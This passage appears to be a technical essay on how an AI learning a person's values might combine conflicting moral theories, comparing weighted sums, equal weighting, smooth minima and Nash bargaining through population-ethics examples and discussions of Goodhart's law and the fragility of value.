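Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark*, repeated the study with data up to 2023. They again found no strategy that won on every dataset and measure. But rival strategies significantly beat equal shares on return relative to risk in 19 cases, compared with five in the original study. Gelmini and Uberti think the higher volatility of recent markets probably explains the difference. They also found more wins when the models used all the earlier data instead of only the last 120 months.

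### Whether the analogy holds

Researchers could tell which set of weights did better in these studies by comparing predictions with grades, diagnoses or returns. Armstrong's case has no such outcome to compare with. If there is nothing left to find out, the counts aren't estimates of some better set of weights, so estimation error is no reason to replace them.

Even if the hundred runs were a sample, ordinary sampling error wouldn't justify equal weights. The average view's share of 15% would have a standard error of about 3.6 percentage points. Equal weighting raises that share by 18 points, about five times the standard error.

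Dawes also compared equal weights with weights fitted to the judges, which, like 45-15-40, come from a person's own judgements. In every row of the table, equal weights predicted the patients' diagnoses or the students' results better than the fitted weights did. But the fitted weights would have been the natural choice for representing what the judges thought, and Armstrong's aim is closer to that, since he wants to work out the person's own values.

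Another difference is how much the weights matter. Dawes found that many different weights give similar predictions, as long as the predictors aren't negatively correlated. For two uncorrelated predictors on the same scale, the predictions from doubling the weight of one correlate at 0.80 with those from doubling the weight of the other.

Across the four populations, however, the total and average views have a correlation of −0.92. If we put both on the same scale, the sums that double the total view's weight and the sums that double the average view's weight have a correlation of about −0.47, so they tend to rank the populations in opposite directions. A choice of weights that would make little difference in one of Dawes's predictions can therefore decide which population ranks first.

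Equal weights can also help people agree when there is no outcome to predict. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace their standard bullets with hollow-point ones, and civil liberties and minority groups objected. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked policymakers what mattered, then had ballistics experts rate the bullets on how well they stopped someone from firing back, how likely they were to cause serious injury, and how likely they were to harm bystanders. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman suggested equal ones, and the city council accepted the resulting choice.

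That agreement was easier to reach because the chosen bullet was better than the standard one at stopping people and less likely to injure them or harm bystanders. None of W, X, Y and Z has that kind of advantage over another. Supporters of the total view might still accept equal weights as a fair way to settle the matter, but they would be agreeing to W, which their theory ranks last.

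## Taking a smooth minimum

Equal weighting raises the average view's influence on every comparison, even when no option does badly on that view. Armstrong's fourth procedure keeps the weights at 45-15-40 and gives extra influence to whichever theory an option scores lowest on, so a high score on one theory can't easily make up for a very low score on another.

### From the plain minimum to a smooth one

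Under the plain minimum, an option's value is its lowest score. On the min-max scale, W scores 0 on the total view, and Z scores 0 on the other two theories. Y's lowest score is 0.101 and X's is 0.293, both on the average view. X, with 50 people at welfare 30, therefore ranks first.

The weights have no effect under this rule. X would still win whether the average view had one answer in a hundred or ninety in a hundred. An improvement also makes no difference unless it raises the lowest score, so raising X's score on the total view from 0.333 to 1 would change nothing.

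A smooth minimum avoids both problems. Write p for a theory's weight, u for an option's score on that theory, and b for a positive number that sets how strongly the result leans towards the lowest score:

S = −(1/b) · ln(p₁·e^(−b·u₁) + p₂·e^(−b·u₂) + p₃·e^(−b·u₃))

Each term inside the brackets shrinks quickly as its score rises, so low scores contribute most of the sum. The logarithm and the factor −1/b convert the sum back to the original scale. An option that scores 0.5 on every theory gets 0.5. If the scores differ, S lies between the lowest of them and the weighted sum.

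For Y with b at 5, the total view contributes 0.45 × e⁻⁴, or about 0.008. The compromise theory also contributes about 0.008, and the average view contributes 0.091. The three add up to 0.107, which gives S = 0.448. Because Y scores so low on the average view, that view supplies 85% of the sum even though it has only 15 of the hundred answers.

| b | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 (weighted sum) | 0.466 | 0.594 | **0.689** | 0.450 |
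| 1 | 0.376 | 0.542 | **0.654** | 0.335 |
| 5 | 0.156 | 0.420 | **0.448** | 0.118 |
| 10 | 0.080 | **0.373** | 0.290 | 0.060 |
| 20 | 0.040 | **0.345** | 0.196 | 0.030 |
| Very large (plain minimum) | 0 | **0.293** | 0.101 | 0 |

The choice switches from Y to X when b is about 5.9. W and Z never win with these weights. With equal weights, W wins when b is 0.5, Y when it is 1 and X when it is 2.

Armstrong asks for "some smooth minimum" and gives no value for b. The hundred answers don't determine b either, because they show which theory the person endorses but not how much of one theory's score the person would give up for another's. The effect of b also depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every normalised score has the same effect on the choice as doubling b, so a value that seems moderate under min-max may be extreme under another normalisation rule.

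### What a single theory can do

Every term inside the logarithm is positive, so the sum is at least as large as any one term, p·e^(−b·u). Taking logarithms and dividing by −b gives a limit that holds for each theory separately:

S ≤ u + (1/b) · ln(1/p)

Each theory therefore puts a ceiling on an option's combined score, however well the option does on the others. The fewer answers a theory has, the higher its ceiling. These are the ceilings for an option that scores 0 on a theory:

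| Answers for the theory | b = 5 | b = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
| 15 | 0.379 | 0.190 |
| 1 | 0.921 | 0.461 |

With b at 10, the average view limits Y's score to 0.101 + 0.190 = 0.291. Y's actual score is 0.290, so the other two theories have almost no effect on it.

A theory with one answer has much less power under the smooth minimum than under the plain minimum. Suppose one of the 45 answers for the total view had instead gone to a fourth theory that scores Y at 0 and the other populations at 1. With b at 5, Y's score drops from 0.448 to 0.430, still above X's 0.423. Under the plain minimum, Y's score would have dropped to 0.

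Very high scores also have a limited effect. As a theory's score for an option grows, its term shrinks towards zero, so further increases barely raise S. If an option scores m on all the other theories, S cannot exceed m + (1/b)·ln(1/(1 − p)). With b at 5, a high score on the total view can therefore raise S to at most 0.12 above m.

This limit keeps large populations from dominating even on a fixed scale. On the scale set by W, X, Y and Z, population V, which has 10,000 people at welfare 1, easily won the weighted sum. With b at 5, its smooth minimum is only 0.120, against 0.448 for Y, and it would be no higher with a trillion people. The same limit explains why Armstrong thought a smooth minimum would cope with the badly defined preference for paperclips. If that preference is one of a thousand with equal weight, the error adds about 0.0002.

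The protection works in only one direction, though, because a theory can also give an option a hugely negative score on a fixed scale. With b at 5, if one answer in a hundred favours a theory that scores an option at −3, the option's combined score is −2.08 or lower, even if the other 99 answers favour theories that rank it first. A smooth minimum can thus replace fanatically pursuing enormous gains with fanatically avoiding enormous losses. Min-max normalisation within each decision prevents this, because no score can fall below 0, but it brings back the faults of narrow normalisation.

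### Armstrong's own formula

Earlier in 2019, Armstrong had sketched a different smooth minimum for two things he values in himself, being generous and reading interesting books. Write G and R for how well his life goes in each respect, and λ for the fixed weight of each:

Score = (λ_G·e^(−G)·G + λ_R·e^(−R)·R) / (e^(−G) + e^(−R))

A smooth minimum is a kind of average in which a value's weight falls as the person gets more of it. When G is high and R is low, reading gets most of the weight.

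The formula can give a better life a lower score. With both λs set to 1, a life with G at 2 and R at 0 scores 0.238, but raising G to 3 lowers the score to 0.142. Raising G increases the number that goes into the weighted average but also reduces its weight. Once G is more than one point above that average, the loss of weight has the larger effect and the score falls.

That can't happen if all scores lie between 0 and 1. But this formula gives only slightly more weight to the lowest score, and multiplying the exponents by b to increase that weight cuts the safe gap from 1 to 1/b. With b at 5 and the 45-15-40 weights built into the shares, X's average is 0.337. If X's score on the compromise theory fell from 1 to 0.6, its average would rise to 0.361.

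The logarithmic version never does this, because each exponential term falls whenever its score rises. Armstrong wrote that he would maximise "something like" his formula, so the fault is in a rough formula that he can replace without changing his position.

### Multiplying the scores

Power means give another route from the weighted sum to the minimum. They raise each score to a power r, take the weighted sum, and undo the power:

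M = (p₁·u₁ʳ + p₂·u₂ʳ + p₃·u₃ʳ)^(1/r)

When r is 1, this is the weighted sum. As r falls far below zero, it approaches the plain minimum. On the way, as r passes through zero, it becomes a product in which the weights are exponents:

M = u₁^p₁ · u₂^p₂ · u₃^p₃

W and Z each score 0 on at least one theory, so their products are 0. Y gets 0.582 and X gets 0.507. Y stays ahead until r falls to about −0.65, and at r = −1, X leads Y by 0.442 to 0.391.

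The product is a weighted form of the Nash rule that Kaczmarek and colleagues use to pick among trades. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, examine it as a general answer to moral uncertainty. They treat the theories as imaginary bargainers, use credences as the exponents, and measure each theory's score from a disagreement point d, which stands for what happens if the bargaining fails:

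Nash product = (u₁ − d₁)^p₁ · (u₂ − d₂)^p₂ · (u₃ − d₃)^p₃

Setting d at each theory's worst score gives the product above, so this version picks Y from the four populations. With equal exponents, it would pick X.

Like the unweighted Nash rule, this rule needs no common unit. Splitting a theory in two also doesn't change the result, because a score raised to the power 0.25 times the same score raised to the power 0.20 is that score raised to the power 0.45. The Nash product therefore avoids the exchange-rate problem of the weighted sum and the counting problem of rounding.

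The Nash product also resists some kinds of fanaticism. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects can't suffer. There are about 10¹⁹ insects alive, so a calculation of expected value could have her devote her life to them anyway. Under the Nash product, multiplying the number of insects at stake wouldn't give more influence to the theory that they can suffer.

But the rule can still favor a theory with very little credence if disagreement would be far worse according to the other theory. Suppose one theory has 99% credence and scores two options 1 and 0, and the other has 1% and scores them 0 and 1. If disagreement scores −100 on the first theory and 0 on the second, the rule picks the second option, because the first theory's weak bargaining position outweighs its higher credence.

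Taking the logarithm of the Nash product turns it into a weighted sum, p₁·ln(u₁ − d₁) + p₂·ln(u₂ − d₂) + p₃·ln(u₃ − d₃). The exponential smooth minimum likewise ranks options by a weighted sum of −e^(−b·u). Both apply a function that flattens as the score rises to each theory's score, then add the results. The difference from the ordinary weighted sum is that increases in a theory's score have diminishing returns, and much of the argument is about whether they should.

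### Preferences about the world and about oneself

Armstrong wanted two procedures because of his own values. He cares about reducing existential risk and reducing poverty, and he is content to add these up. If that means working on only one, he accepts it, because that is where his effort does the most good. But he would complain if adding up generosity and reading meant that he never read again, or was never generous again.

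He concluded that sums suit preferences about the world, and that smooth minima suit preferences about personal identity (the sort of person one wants to be). The total, average and compromise theories rank whole populations, so preferences based on them seem to be about the world. By his distinction, the person in the 45-15-40 case should therefore use the sum.

But his comfort with the sum seems to depend on being one contributor among many. Someone who gives only to reducing existential risk can expect others to work on poverty. If an AI shapes the whole future on a person's behalf, nobody else is left to provide what maximizing the sum leaves out. The argument for a smooth minimum in the population case is therefore stronger than the division suggests.

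*Full toy model for preference learning* shows how such a preference might appear in someone's answers. Two robots sort objects into bins in the same room. When asked beforehand, one robot values its own sorting and the other's equally. When asked midway, it prioritises its own sorting until it has achieved at least as much as the other robot, after which it doesn't mind which of them does more. The post treats this midway preference as roughly the minimum of the two robots' achievements and smooths it. The fit is loose, because a true minimum would favour the other robot once the first had pulled ahead.

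Armstrong first proposed a sum, then a smooth minimum for some preferences. He later moved away from choosing the formula in advance and thought that the AI should copy the rates at which people actually trade off their preferences. The AI would have to consider how a person's rates change in situations where some preferences are much better satisfied than they are today, then fit a general formula that smooths out the noise. A commenter recalled that the philosopher Brian Barry had suggested treating principles such as equity and efficiency in much the same way, with the indifference curves that economists use for trade-offs between goods such as grapes and potatoes.

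This would base b on the person's attitudes. In the weighted sum, a small gain on the average view is always worth a third as much as an equal gain on the total view, because the weights are 15 and 45. In the smooth minimum with b at 5, it is worth about 0.4 times as much at X and about 11 times as much at Y. Someone whose own rates of exchange between the two views change that sharply from X to Y has a b of about 5, and someone whose rates hardly change should use the weighted sum.

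These rates are hardest to learn in the cases that matter most for population ethics. Armstrong notes that most of the field's paradoxes involve situations very unlike the present, and he would let people's meta-preferences, including any universal moral principles they hold, limit what happens in those situations. A person who can't say which of two populations is better is unlikely to have a reliable exchange rate between theories at each one. Still, a few rough answers would be better evidence about b than no answers.

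### The zero point

Unlike a weighted sum, a smooth minimum depends on where each theory's zero is set. We can see this by keeping the units of mean-max normalisation and moving only the zero. If each theory's worst option scores 0, the lowest scores of X and Y are 0.450 and 0.155, so the plain minimum picks X. If each theory's average score is 0 instead, their lowest scores are −0.429 and −0.380, so it picks Y. X's lowest score now comes from the total view, on which X is well below average.

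In the exponential version, moving a theory's zero is equivalent to changing its weight. Lowering all its scores by k multiplies its term by e^(b·k). With b at 5 and the min-max scale, subtracting 0.1 from every score on the average view has the same effect as raising its count from 15 to about 25 while keeping the other two counts the same. This switches the choice from Y to X. The counts 45-15-40 therefore have a definite meaning only once the zero points are fixed.

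The population theories have no obvious common zero. A world with no people scores 0 on both the total view and the compromise theory, but it has no average, because the formula would divide by zero.

Bargaining has the same problem with its disagreement point, the outcome if the theories fail to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that theories don't really bargain, so there is no fact about what that outcome would be. It might be each theory's worst score, the result of doing nothing, or the expected result of a random dictator. With a random dictator, none of the four populations on its own improves on disagreement for all three theories. If lotteries are available, the bargaining rule picks one with about a 79% chance of Y and a 21% chance of W. In *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant 2022), each theory's representative receives a share of the person's resources in proportion to credence,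 which suggests another disagreement point, in which each representative spends its own share.

Using the worst score lets hopeless options affect the result. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Abdullah distributes grants and is torn between a version of utilitarianism that counts all sentient creatures and one that counts only humans.

| Proposal | All creatures | Humans only |
|---|---|---|
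| Cash transfers to poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease locally | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals to study migraine | −50 | 0 |

Nobody would fund the fourth proposal, since cash transfers are better on both theories. Suppose Abdullah's credence is evenly split between the theories. Without the fourth proposal, the worst scores are 10 and 0, and the Nash product picks the disease programme. Adding the fourth proposal lowers the worst score in the first column to −50. The cash transfers then have gains of 60 and 10, and the disease programme has gains of 65 and 9, so the Nash product picks the cash transfers.

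Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest taking the worst scores only from options that no other option beats on every theory. That removes the rat experiment and restores the disease programme. It wouldn't help with options like Z, which one theory ranks last and another ranks first. Using a smooth minimum requires defending both a zero point and a unit, whereas the weighted sum needs only the unit and the Nash product only the zero point.

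### Coin tosses

A smooth minimum also has to be combined with risk, and there are two ways to do this. Suppose two equally weighted theories give three options the scores (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). A coin toss between the first two options has an expected score of 0.5 on both theories, so both rank it above the third.

One way is to apply the minimum to each outcome and then take the expected value. Either result of the toss has a minimum of 0, so the toss is worth 0, while the third option is worth 0.4. The person therefore picks the third option, even though every theory ranks it below the toss. The smooth minimum leads to the same choice whenever b is above about 0.82.

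The other way is to calculate each theory's expected score first and then apply the minimum to those scores. The toss is then worth 0.5 and wins, which agrees with both theories' rankings. But the person now values the toss more than either of its possible results, each worth 0. Once the coin has landed on the first option, they would rather have the third. If they could switch and always did, they would end up with 0.4 on both theories, less than the expected 0.5 from the toss.

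Each method gives up one premise of Harsanyi's theorem. Applying the smooth minimum to outcomes produces an ordinary utility function, so the person's choices between gambles are coherent, but the person can end up choosing a gamble that every theory ranks below the alternative. Applying it to expected scores prevents this, but the combined ranking no longer follows expected utility.

The plain minimum picks X from the four populations when it is applied to outcomes. When it is applied to expected scores, it picks a lottery with about a 48% chance of W, a 37% chance of Z and a 15% chance of Y, which gives every theory an expected score of 0.49. This lottery has no chance of producing X and an 85% chance of producing a population that at least one theory ranks last. The Nash product, which also uses expected scores, is less extreme. If each theory's worst score is set to zero, it ranks an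 83% chance of Y and a 17% chance of W above Y for certain.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt regard this tendency to favour lotteries as a defect. They describe James, who has a charitable budget for poverty and animal welfare and feels strongly inclined to give to both. With constant returns, a weighted sum would give the whole budget to one cause, as it did with Jane's fortune, while the Nash product would split it in proportion to his credences. But under the Nash product, it would be just as good for James to toss a suitably weighted coin and give everything to the winning cause. Few people who want to split their giving would accept that as a substitute.

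Lotteries also cause problems when a person makes several decisions. In another of their examples, Jenny has equal credence in total utilitarianism and in a common-sense theory. She must kill one person or let two die, and give money either to reduce extinction risk or to help local homeless people. The table gives the total utilitarian score first.

| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
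| Help homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If she considers both decisions together, maximizing the Nash product means letting the two die and giving to reducing extinction risk, which scores 9 on each theory. If she considers them separately, it means tossing a coin for each, and her expected score on each theory is 0. Nobody can consider every decision of a lifetime at once, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think a usable procedure should lead to similar choices either way. A weighted sum with a fixed scale does so here, because each theory's score is the sum of its scores for the killing and the donation.

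Largely for these reasons, they tentatively conclude that bargaining is worse than at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness, though they think bargaining's resistance to fanaticism might justify disagreeing.

A better defence of the smooth minimum applies it to outcomes and relies on the fuzzy reading, on which a person may reasonably refuse such a toss. Armstrong wouldn't want a coin to decide whether he becomes generous but never reads, or reads but is never generous. The objection from unanimity then applies only to gambles, because the exponential smooth minimum always ranks one certain outcome above another when every theory does.

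Economists have found similar conflicts when combining people's welfare. *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023) proposes a dominance principle for choices under risk. Maximising the expected welfare of the worst-off person violates it, and so does ranking outcomes by total welfare and then judging each gamble by its worst possible total. People have claims that theories may lack, so a principle that is compelling when combining people's welfare may be easier to give up when combining theories.

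### Experiments

In *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2023) tested procedures of this kind on simple simulated agents. They compared these with an earlier method that adds up −e^(−x) over an agent's objectives, where x is the score on each objective. This method ranks options exactly as the smooth minimum does when the weights are equal and b is 1.

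In one test, an agent moved between squares that supplied food and drink. An agent that maximised a plain sum settled on one resource and neglected the other, while an agent that used the smooth minimum kept up its supply of both. The researchers then added a square with gold, which never ran down, and raised the gold's value step by step. The smooth-minimum agent went there less often once the gold became very valuable, because its scores for gold were already on the flat part of the curve.

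Smith and colleagues preferred a function that keeps the exponential for negative scores but uses a logarithm for positive ones, so that further gains always add value. When the gold was worth most, an agent using this function spent about 258 of the last 5,000 steps collecting gold, compared with 40 for the older method, and gave up only a little food and drink. In four other small worlds, they compared the function with a method that first secures a minimum level of safety and then pursues its main goal. Agents using the new function made fewer mistakes while learning to carry breakable bottles, but did worse at a box-pushing puzzle. Because these worlds were tiny and had only two or three objectives, the results mainly illustrate how the curves behave.

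More recent work applies the plain minimum to people's conflicting preferences about language models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) describes weighted sums as a common way to combine several such goals and conflicts between the goals as an open challenge. MaxMin-RLHF (Chakraborty et al., 2024) instead tries to do as well as possible for the group whose preferences the model satisfies least. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits MaxMin-RLHF and several rivals with making the rule for combining preferences more explicit, but cautions that some of this work is not yet settled practice. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also calls MaxMin-RLHF a research formulation and not mainstream practice,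 and adds that its mathematical guarantees don't carry over directly to deployed models. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (October 2026) gives a formal example in which training for the average preference favours a model that neglects a minority of preferences, while training for the worst case favours one that doesn't.

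## Does the fragility of value favour fuzzier procedures?

Armstrong's four procedures range from sharper ones, where a single theory largely determines the result, to fuzzier ones, where every theory continues to influence it. Rounding is the sharpest. Armstrong leans towards the fuzzier procedures because he thinks human value is fragile, meaning that an AI that strongly optimises for values with even one important part missing may lose most of what matters.

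### Versions of the claim

The phrase comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI. His essay *Value is Fragile* (2009) argues that a future would contain almost nothing of worth unless it inherited human values in detail. He imagines a mind that has nearly all of those values but lacks boredom, so it replays one excellent experience forever. Another mind enjoys the feelings of discovery, love and friendship but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real. A third makes real discoveries without anyone experiencing them, though Yudkowsky isn't sure such a mind is possible. He writes that "a single blow and all value shatters", but adds that only some blows would do this.

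Each of these minds lacks a whole component of human values. In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says that readers easily draw the broader lesson that extreme optimisation for any slightly wrong set of values tends to lead somewhere worthless or horrible. He credits Katja Grace with pointing out that Yudkowsky's examples are rather specific kinds of "slightly wrong".

Carlsmith also asks whether the broader claim applies between people. Classical utilitarians count both happiness and suffering, while negative utilitarians care mainly about reducing suffering. The two groups think alike in many ways, but with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss and negative utilitarians would empty it.

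On the narrow version, dropping the average view could be disastrous if it contains something important that the other two lack. On the broad version, it would also be dangerous to set the discount factor g at 0.98 when the person meant 0.99, and no way of combining theories could protect against every error that small.

People also disagree about which losses are disasters. Carlsmith has friends who would be content with endlessly repeated bliss, or with perfect experiences in a simulation.

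### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives the example of a university department that uses its number of publications as a proxy for research success. At first, publishing more improves the research. Eventually the department floods journals with variations of the same paper, so the count keeps rising while the research gets worse.

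Carlsmith describes the closest thing he has seen to a formal argument for fragility. The wrong values may agree with the right ones across familiar options, but a powerful optimiser searches far more widely. If the agreement breaks down among unfamiliar options, the option that is best by the wrong values will be no better, by the right values, than one chosen at random. He doesn't regard this argument as conclusive, because it needs an account of when and why the agreement breaks down.

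The four populations show the effect on a small scale. Suppose we care about average welfare but use total welfare as the proxy. If only W and X are available, we choose X, which has an average of 30. Adding Y changes the choice to Y, which has a higher total but an average of 11. Adding Z changes it to Z, which has a still higher total but an average of 1.

A proxy that is accurate everywhere doesn't have this problem, which arises with proxies that work in familiar cases but fail badly in others. If a proxy's score for every option is within 0.05 of the true score, choosing by the proxy loses at most 0.1, however many options there are. Changing the weights from 45-15-40 to 40-15-45 is an error of this kind, because it never changes a min-max sum by more than 0.05.

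Neth examines a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that describes an outcome by its features, such as happiness and beauty. Each feature has a lowest possible level, and resources are limited. If a proxy ignores some features, fully maximising it drives every ignored feature to its lowest level, because any resources still used on those features could instead raise one that the proxy counts.

Maximising a proxy that ignores some feature of value isn't always worse than doing nothing. In Neth's example, true value is happiness plus beauty, and the best achievable outcome has about 3.3 of each. Maximising happiness alone gives about 4.25 happiness and no beauty, which is a loss for someone who started with 3 of each but a small gain for someone who started with 2 of each. Neth concludes that maximising a proxy eventually does harm when the world already has a reasonable amount of some ignored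 feature and when losing that feature completely would leave things worse than they are now.

Rounding uses the total view as a proxy for everything the person endorses, and it selects the population that both of the theories it ignores rank last. The parallel with the fragility of value is loose, because the theories' scores aren't separate features that can be raised one at a time, but the result is similar.

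### A model with 1,005 variables

Armstrong is therefore very reluctant to discard a preference, however weak. He argues that keeping a preference that doesn't matter makes the result a little less efficient, while discarding too much could lose most of human value. He also distrusts simplicity, because most imagined AI catastrophes involve an overly simple goal.

His 2018 post *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* tests this kind of caution in a simple model. An AI can divide a budget of 1,000 among 1,005 variables, which all start at 0. It knows five variables that people care about. It also knows that people care about 100 of the other 1,000, but not which 100. Investing x in a variable raises it to √x, so returns diminish.

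Suppose the AI maximises the mean of the five known variables. It invests 200 in each, which raises them to about 14, and leaves the other thousand at 0.

Now suppose the AI maximises the expected mean of all 105 variables that matter. Each hidden variable has a one-in-ten chance of mattering, so it gets a tenth of the weight of a known one. With square-root returns, the best investment in a variable is proportional to the square of its weight, so the AI spends 100 times as much on each known variable as on each hidden one. The known variables reach about 8.2 and the hidden ones about 0.82.

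Armstrong then makes between 1 and 99 of the hidden variables "stiff", meaning much harder to raise. Maximising the expected mean leaves these barely above 0. He finds this unsatisfactory, because people very probably care about some of them.

His last objective is the expected minimum of the 105 variables. The AI then raises all the variables that aren't stiff to the same level, since extra investment in one can't raise the minimum. When few variables are stiff, it spends little on them and gambles that people care about none of them. With 40 stiff variables, the gamble has only about a 1.4% chance of success, so the AI raises all 1,005 variables to the same level. These are the levels in that case:

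| Objective | Known | Hidden | Stiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the known five | 14.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected mean of the 105 | 8.3 | 0.83 | almost 0 |
| Expected minimum of the 105 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The last row depends on how much investment the stiff variables need. Armstrong says they need 40 times the investment to reach the same value, but the gamble would then never be worthwhile, because protecting a single stiff variable would take about 4% of the budget and remove a 10% risk of a minimum of 0. The table instead uses 1,600 times the investment, which fits the behaviour he reports and means that the same investment yields a fortieth of the value. At 40 times, the last row would be 0.62.

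Armstrong thinks the expected minimum comes much closer to what we would want. But at the higher price, the AI spends over 98% of its budget on 40 stiff variables, only about four of which matter, and the five variables that certainly matter fall from 8.3 to 0.12. Even at the lower price, the stiff variables take 62% of the budget. Keeping preferences that may not matter can therefore sacrifice far more than a little efficiency.

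His argument that keeping everything is the safer mistake depends on value behaving more like a minimum than a mean, which is what the fragility claim says. Suppose that, in the model, the AI knows exactly which 105 variables matter and none is stiff, so it raises each to 3.09. If it also invests equally in one variable that doesn't matter, each of the 105 falls to 3.07. If it instead leaves out one that does matter, the minimum falls to 0, but the mean falls only to 3.07. So if value behaves like a mean, the two mistakes are almost exactly equally bad.

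### When a weighted sum is safe

By December 2019, Armstrong thought a weighted sum could be safe under four conditions. The AI must combine the candidate theories instead of following the most likely one. The candidates must include the right theory, and the method must not give it a low weight merely because it is complicated. The theories' scores must be on a common scale. The theories must also account for any diminishing returns in what we value.

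The last condition changes the behaviour of the robot that stayed forever on the slightly more probable of two squares. Suppose that after n turns on a square, the next turn there is worth 1/(log n + 1) instead of 1. The value falls slowly, to about 0.13 after 1,000 turns. But if the robot also gives later turns slightly less weight, its best policy is to keep returning to both squares, as long as each reward has some chance of being correct.

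Armstrong thinks we fear a single-minded optimiser because we know our values have diminishing returns. We don't regard a universe with twice the friendship and no fun as equal to a balanced one. Two small changes may cancel out, but the same changes made a million times larger will typically make the world much worse.

The first condition, applied to the 45-15-40 case, rules out rounding. The second needs rewording, because on the fuzzy reading there is no single right theory for the set to include. Reworded, it requires that everything the person cares about appear in at least one theory. Armstrong considers this condition the hardest to meet. Min-max normalisation meets the third, at least for a fixed set of options.

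The fourth condition brings the weighted sum close to a smooth minimum, which also applies diminishing returns to each theory's score before adding. The main difference is that the smooth minimum uses the same curve of diminishing returns for every theory, while Armstrong's condition lets the curve depend on what the person values.

### What each procedure protects

The four populations provide a direct test of whether the fuzzier procedures protect more of what the person endorses. These are the min-max scores of each procedure's choice:

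| Procedure | Choice | Total | Average | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding | Z | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted sum, 45-15-40 | Y | 0.800 | 0.101 | 0.786 |
| Equal weighting | W | 0 | 1 | 0.789 |
| Smooth minimum, b = 10 | X | 0.333 | 0.293 | 1 |

Equal weighting selects the option that is worst on the total view, which the person endorses in 45 of the hundred runs. It gives all three theories weight, but high scores on two of them can still make up for a zero on the third. The smooth minimum selects X, which scores at least 0.29 on every theory.

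"Fuzzier" therefore covers two separate changes: spreading the weights more evenly and penalising low scores more heavily. The fragility of value mainly supports the second. Spreading the weights helps a rarely endorsed theory but takes weight from the others.

But this test, like the smooth minimum, depends on the zero point, and the worst available option may still be quite good. If we measure from zero welfare instead of from the worst option, W has 40% of the highest available total welfare, 81% of the highest compromise score and the highest average. Its lowest share is therefore 40%, against 30% for X (its share of the highest average), 11% for Y and 1% for Z, so equal weighting protects most. Since fragility is about losing most of what matters, this measure may be more relevant, although the average view doesn't itself define a zero point.

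### Faulty, missing and opposed theories

Keeping every theory means keeping the badly specified ones. The commenter who imagined a faulty preference giving a world of paperclips an enormous score suspected that capping the scores wouldn't be enough. Even if everyone with technical skills wrote a utility function, and the AI added them up with a cap on each, the outcome might still be nothing like what people value.

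Armstrong preferred a smooth minimum here but still thought discarding preferences was a bad idea. He described keeping them as necessary but not sufficient.

No procedure can protect something that none of the theories includes. In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021), Armstrong says that an AI whose target includes only GDP and human survival will never care about happiness. Neth similarly says that using several proxies at once can help but still leaves out whatever none of them measures. In the model with 1,005 variables, the AI starts with a complete list of candidates, and Armstrong admits that producing such a list is a challenge. We also might not know whether people want a variable to be high or low.

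This is a serious limitation for the three population theories, because they all use the same welfare figures. Suppose the 200 people in Y live the same pleasant day over and over, and our measure of welfare ignores boredom. Y then scores too high on every theory, and changing the weights or b won't correct it. The person's hundred answers are about how to combine lives, so we can learn little from them about what makes a life go well.

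Compromise is also difficult between directly opposed theories, such as Armstrong's example of maximising flourishing lives and negative utilitarianism, where a gain for one is a loss for the other. If one theory scores an option u and its opposite scores it 1 − u, the frontier is straight, so a weighted sum picks one extreme unless the weights are equal. A smooth minimum with equal weights picks the option with u closest to ½, if any options lie between the extremes. If only the two extremes are available, every procedure must either give one theory its worst option or draw lots. Among the four populations, the total and average views are nearly opposed in this way.

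### Demski's doubts about averaging

Abram Demski, another AI alignment researcher, asks in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019) why mixing flawed theories should help at all. If it is unsafe to optimise hard for a theory that is not quite right, it is also unsafe to optimise hard for an average of several such theories, because the average is not quite right either. The average may withstand more optimisation before it fails, but Demski sees this as a difference of degree.

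He also points out that a theory's weight sets the rate at which an optimiser trades it off against others, but doesn't guarantee it any share of the outcome. In the worst case, a theory needs more than half the weight to guarantee it any influence. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the theory's weight is p. An option that scores 0 on the theory can still get a weighted sum of up to 1 − p from the others, while the theory's favourite option gets at least p. The favourite is certain to beat the other option only if p exceeds ½. None of the three population theories has that much weight under 45-15-40 or equal weighting.

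Armstrong replied that this worst case assumes the theory's value is roughly proportional to resources. If losing one key feature sharply reduces that value, the optimiser has a strong reason to preserve it. He thinks that if the ideal utility function is a smooth minimum of some of the candidate features, the best approximation is a smooth minimum of all of them, with different weights.

The ceilings in a smooth minimum do give lightly weighted theories some protection. With b at 10, an option that scores 0 on the average view loses to any option that scores above 0.19 on all three theories. This helps only when such an option exists, and X is the only one of the four populations that scores that high on all three.

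Demski agreed that extra assumptions could help, but was reluctant to make them about resources. He hoped instead that plausible theories would overlap, since they all have to fit the same evidence about a person. Overlap would make it hard to satisfy most of the theories while completely failing one, but he doubted that this was enough. The total and average views support his doubt, because they can both fit the same person's answers and still rank all four populations in opposite orders.

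His other suggestion is to optimise less when we are less sure of the goal. Quantilisation does this by picking at random from the best few per cent of options instead of always taking the top one. For public policy, Neth considers stopping when things get worse, though it can be hard to tell when that is happening or what is causing it. Either approach could be combined with any of Armstrong's procedures, including rounding.

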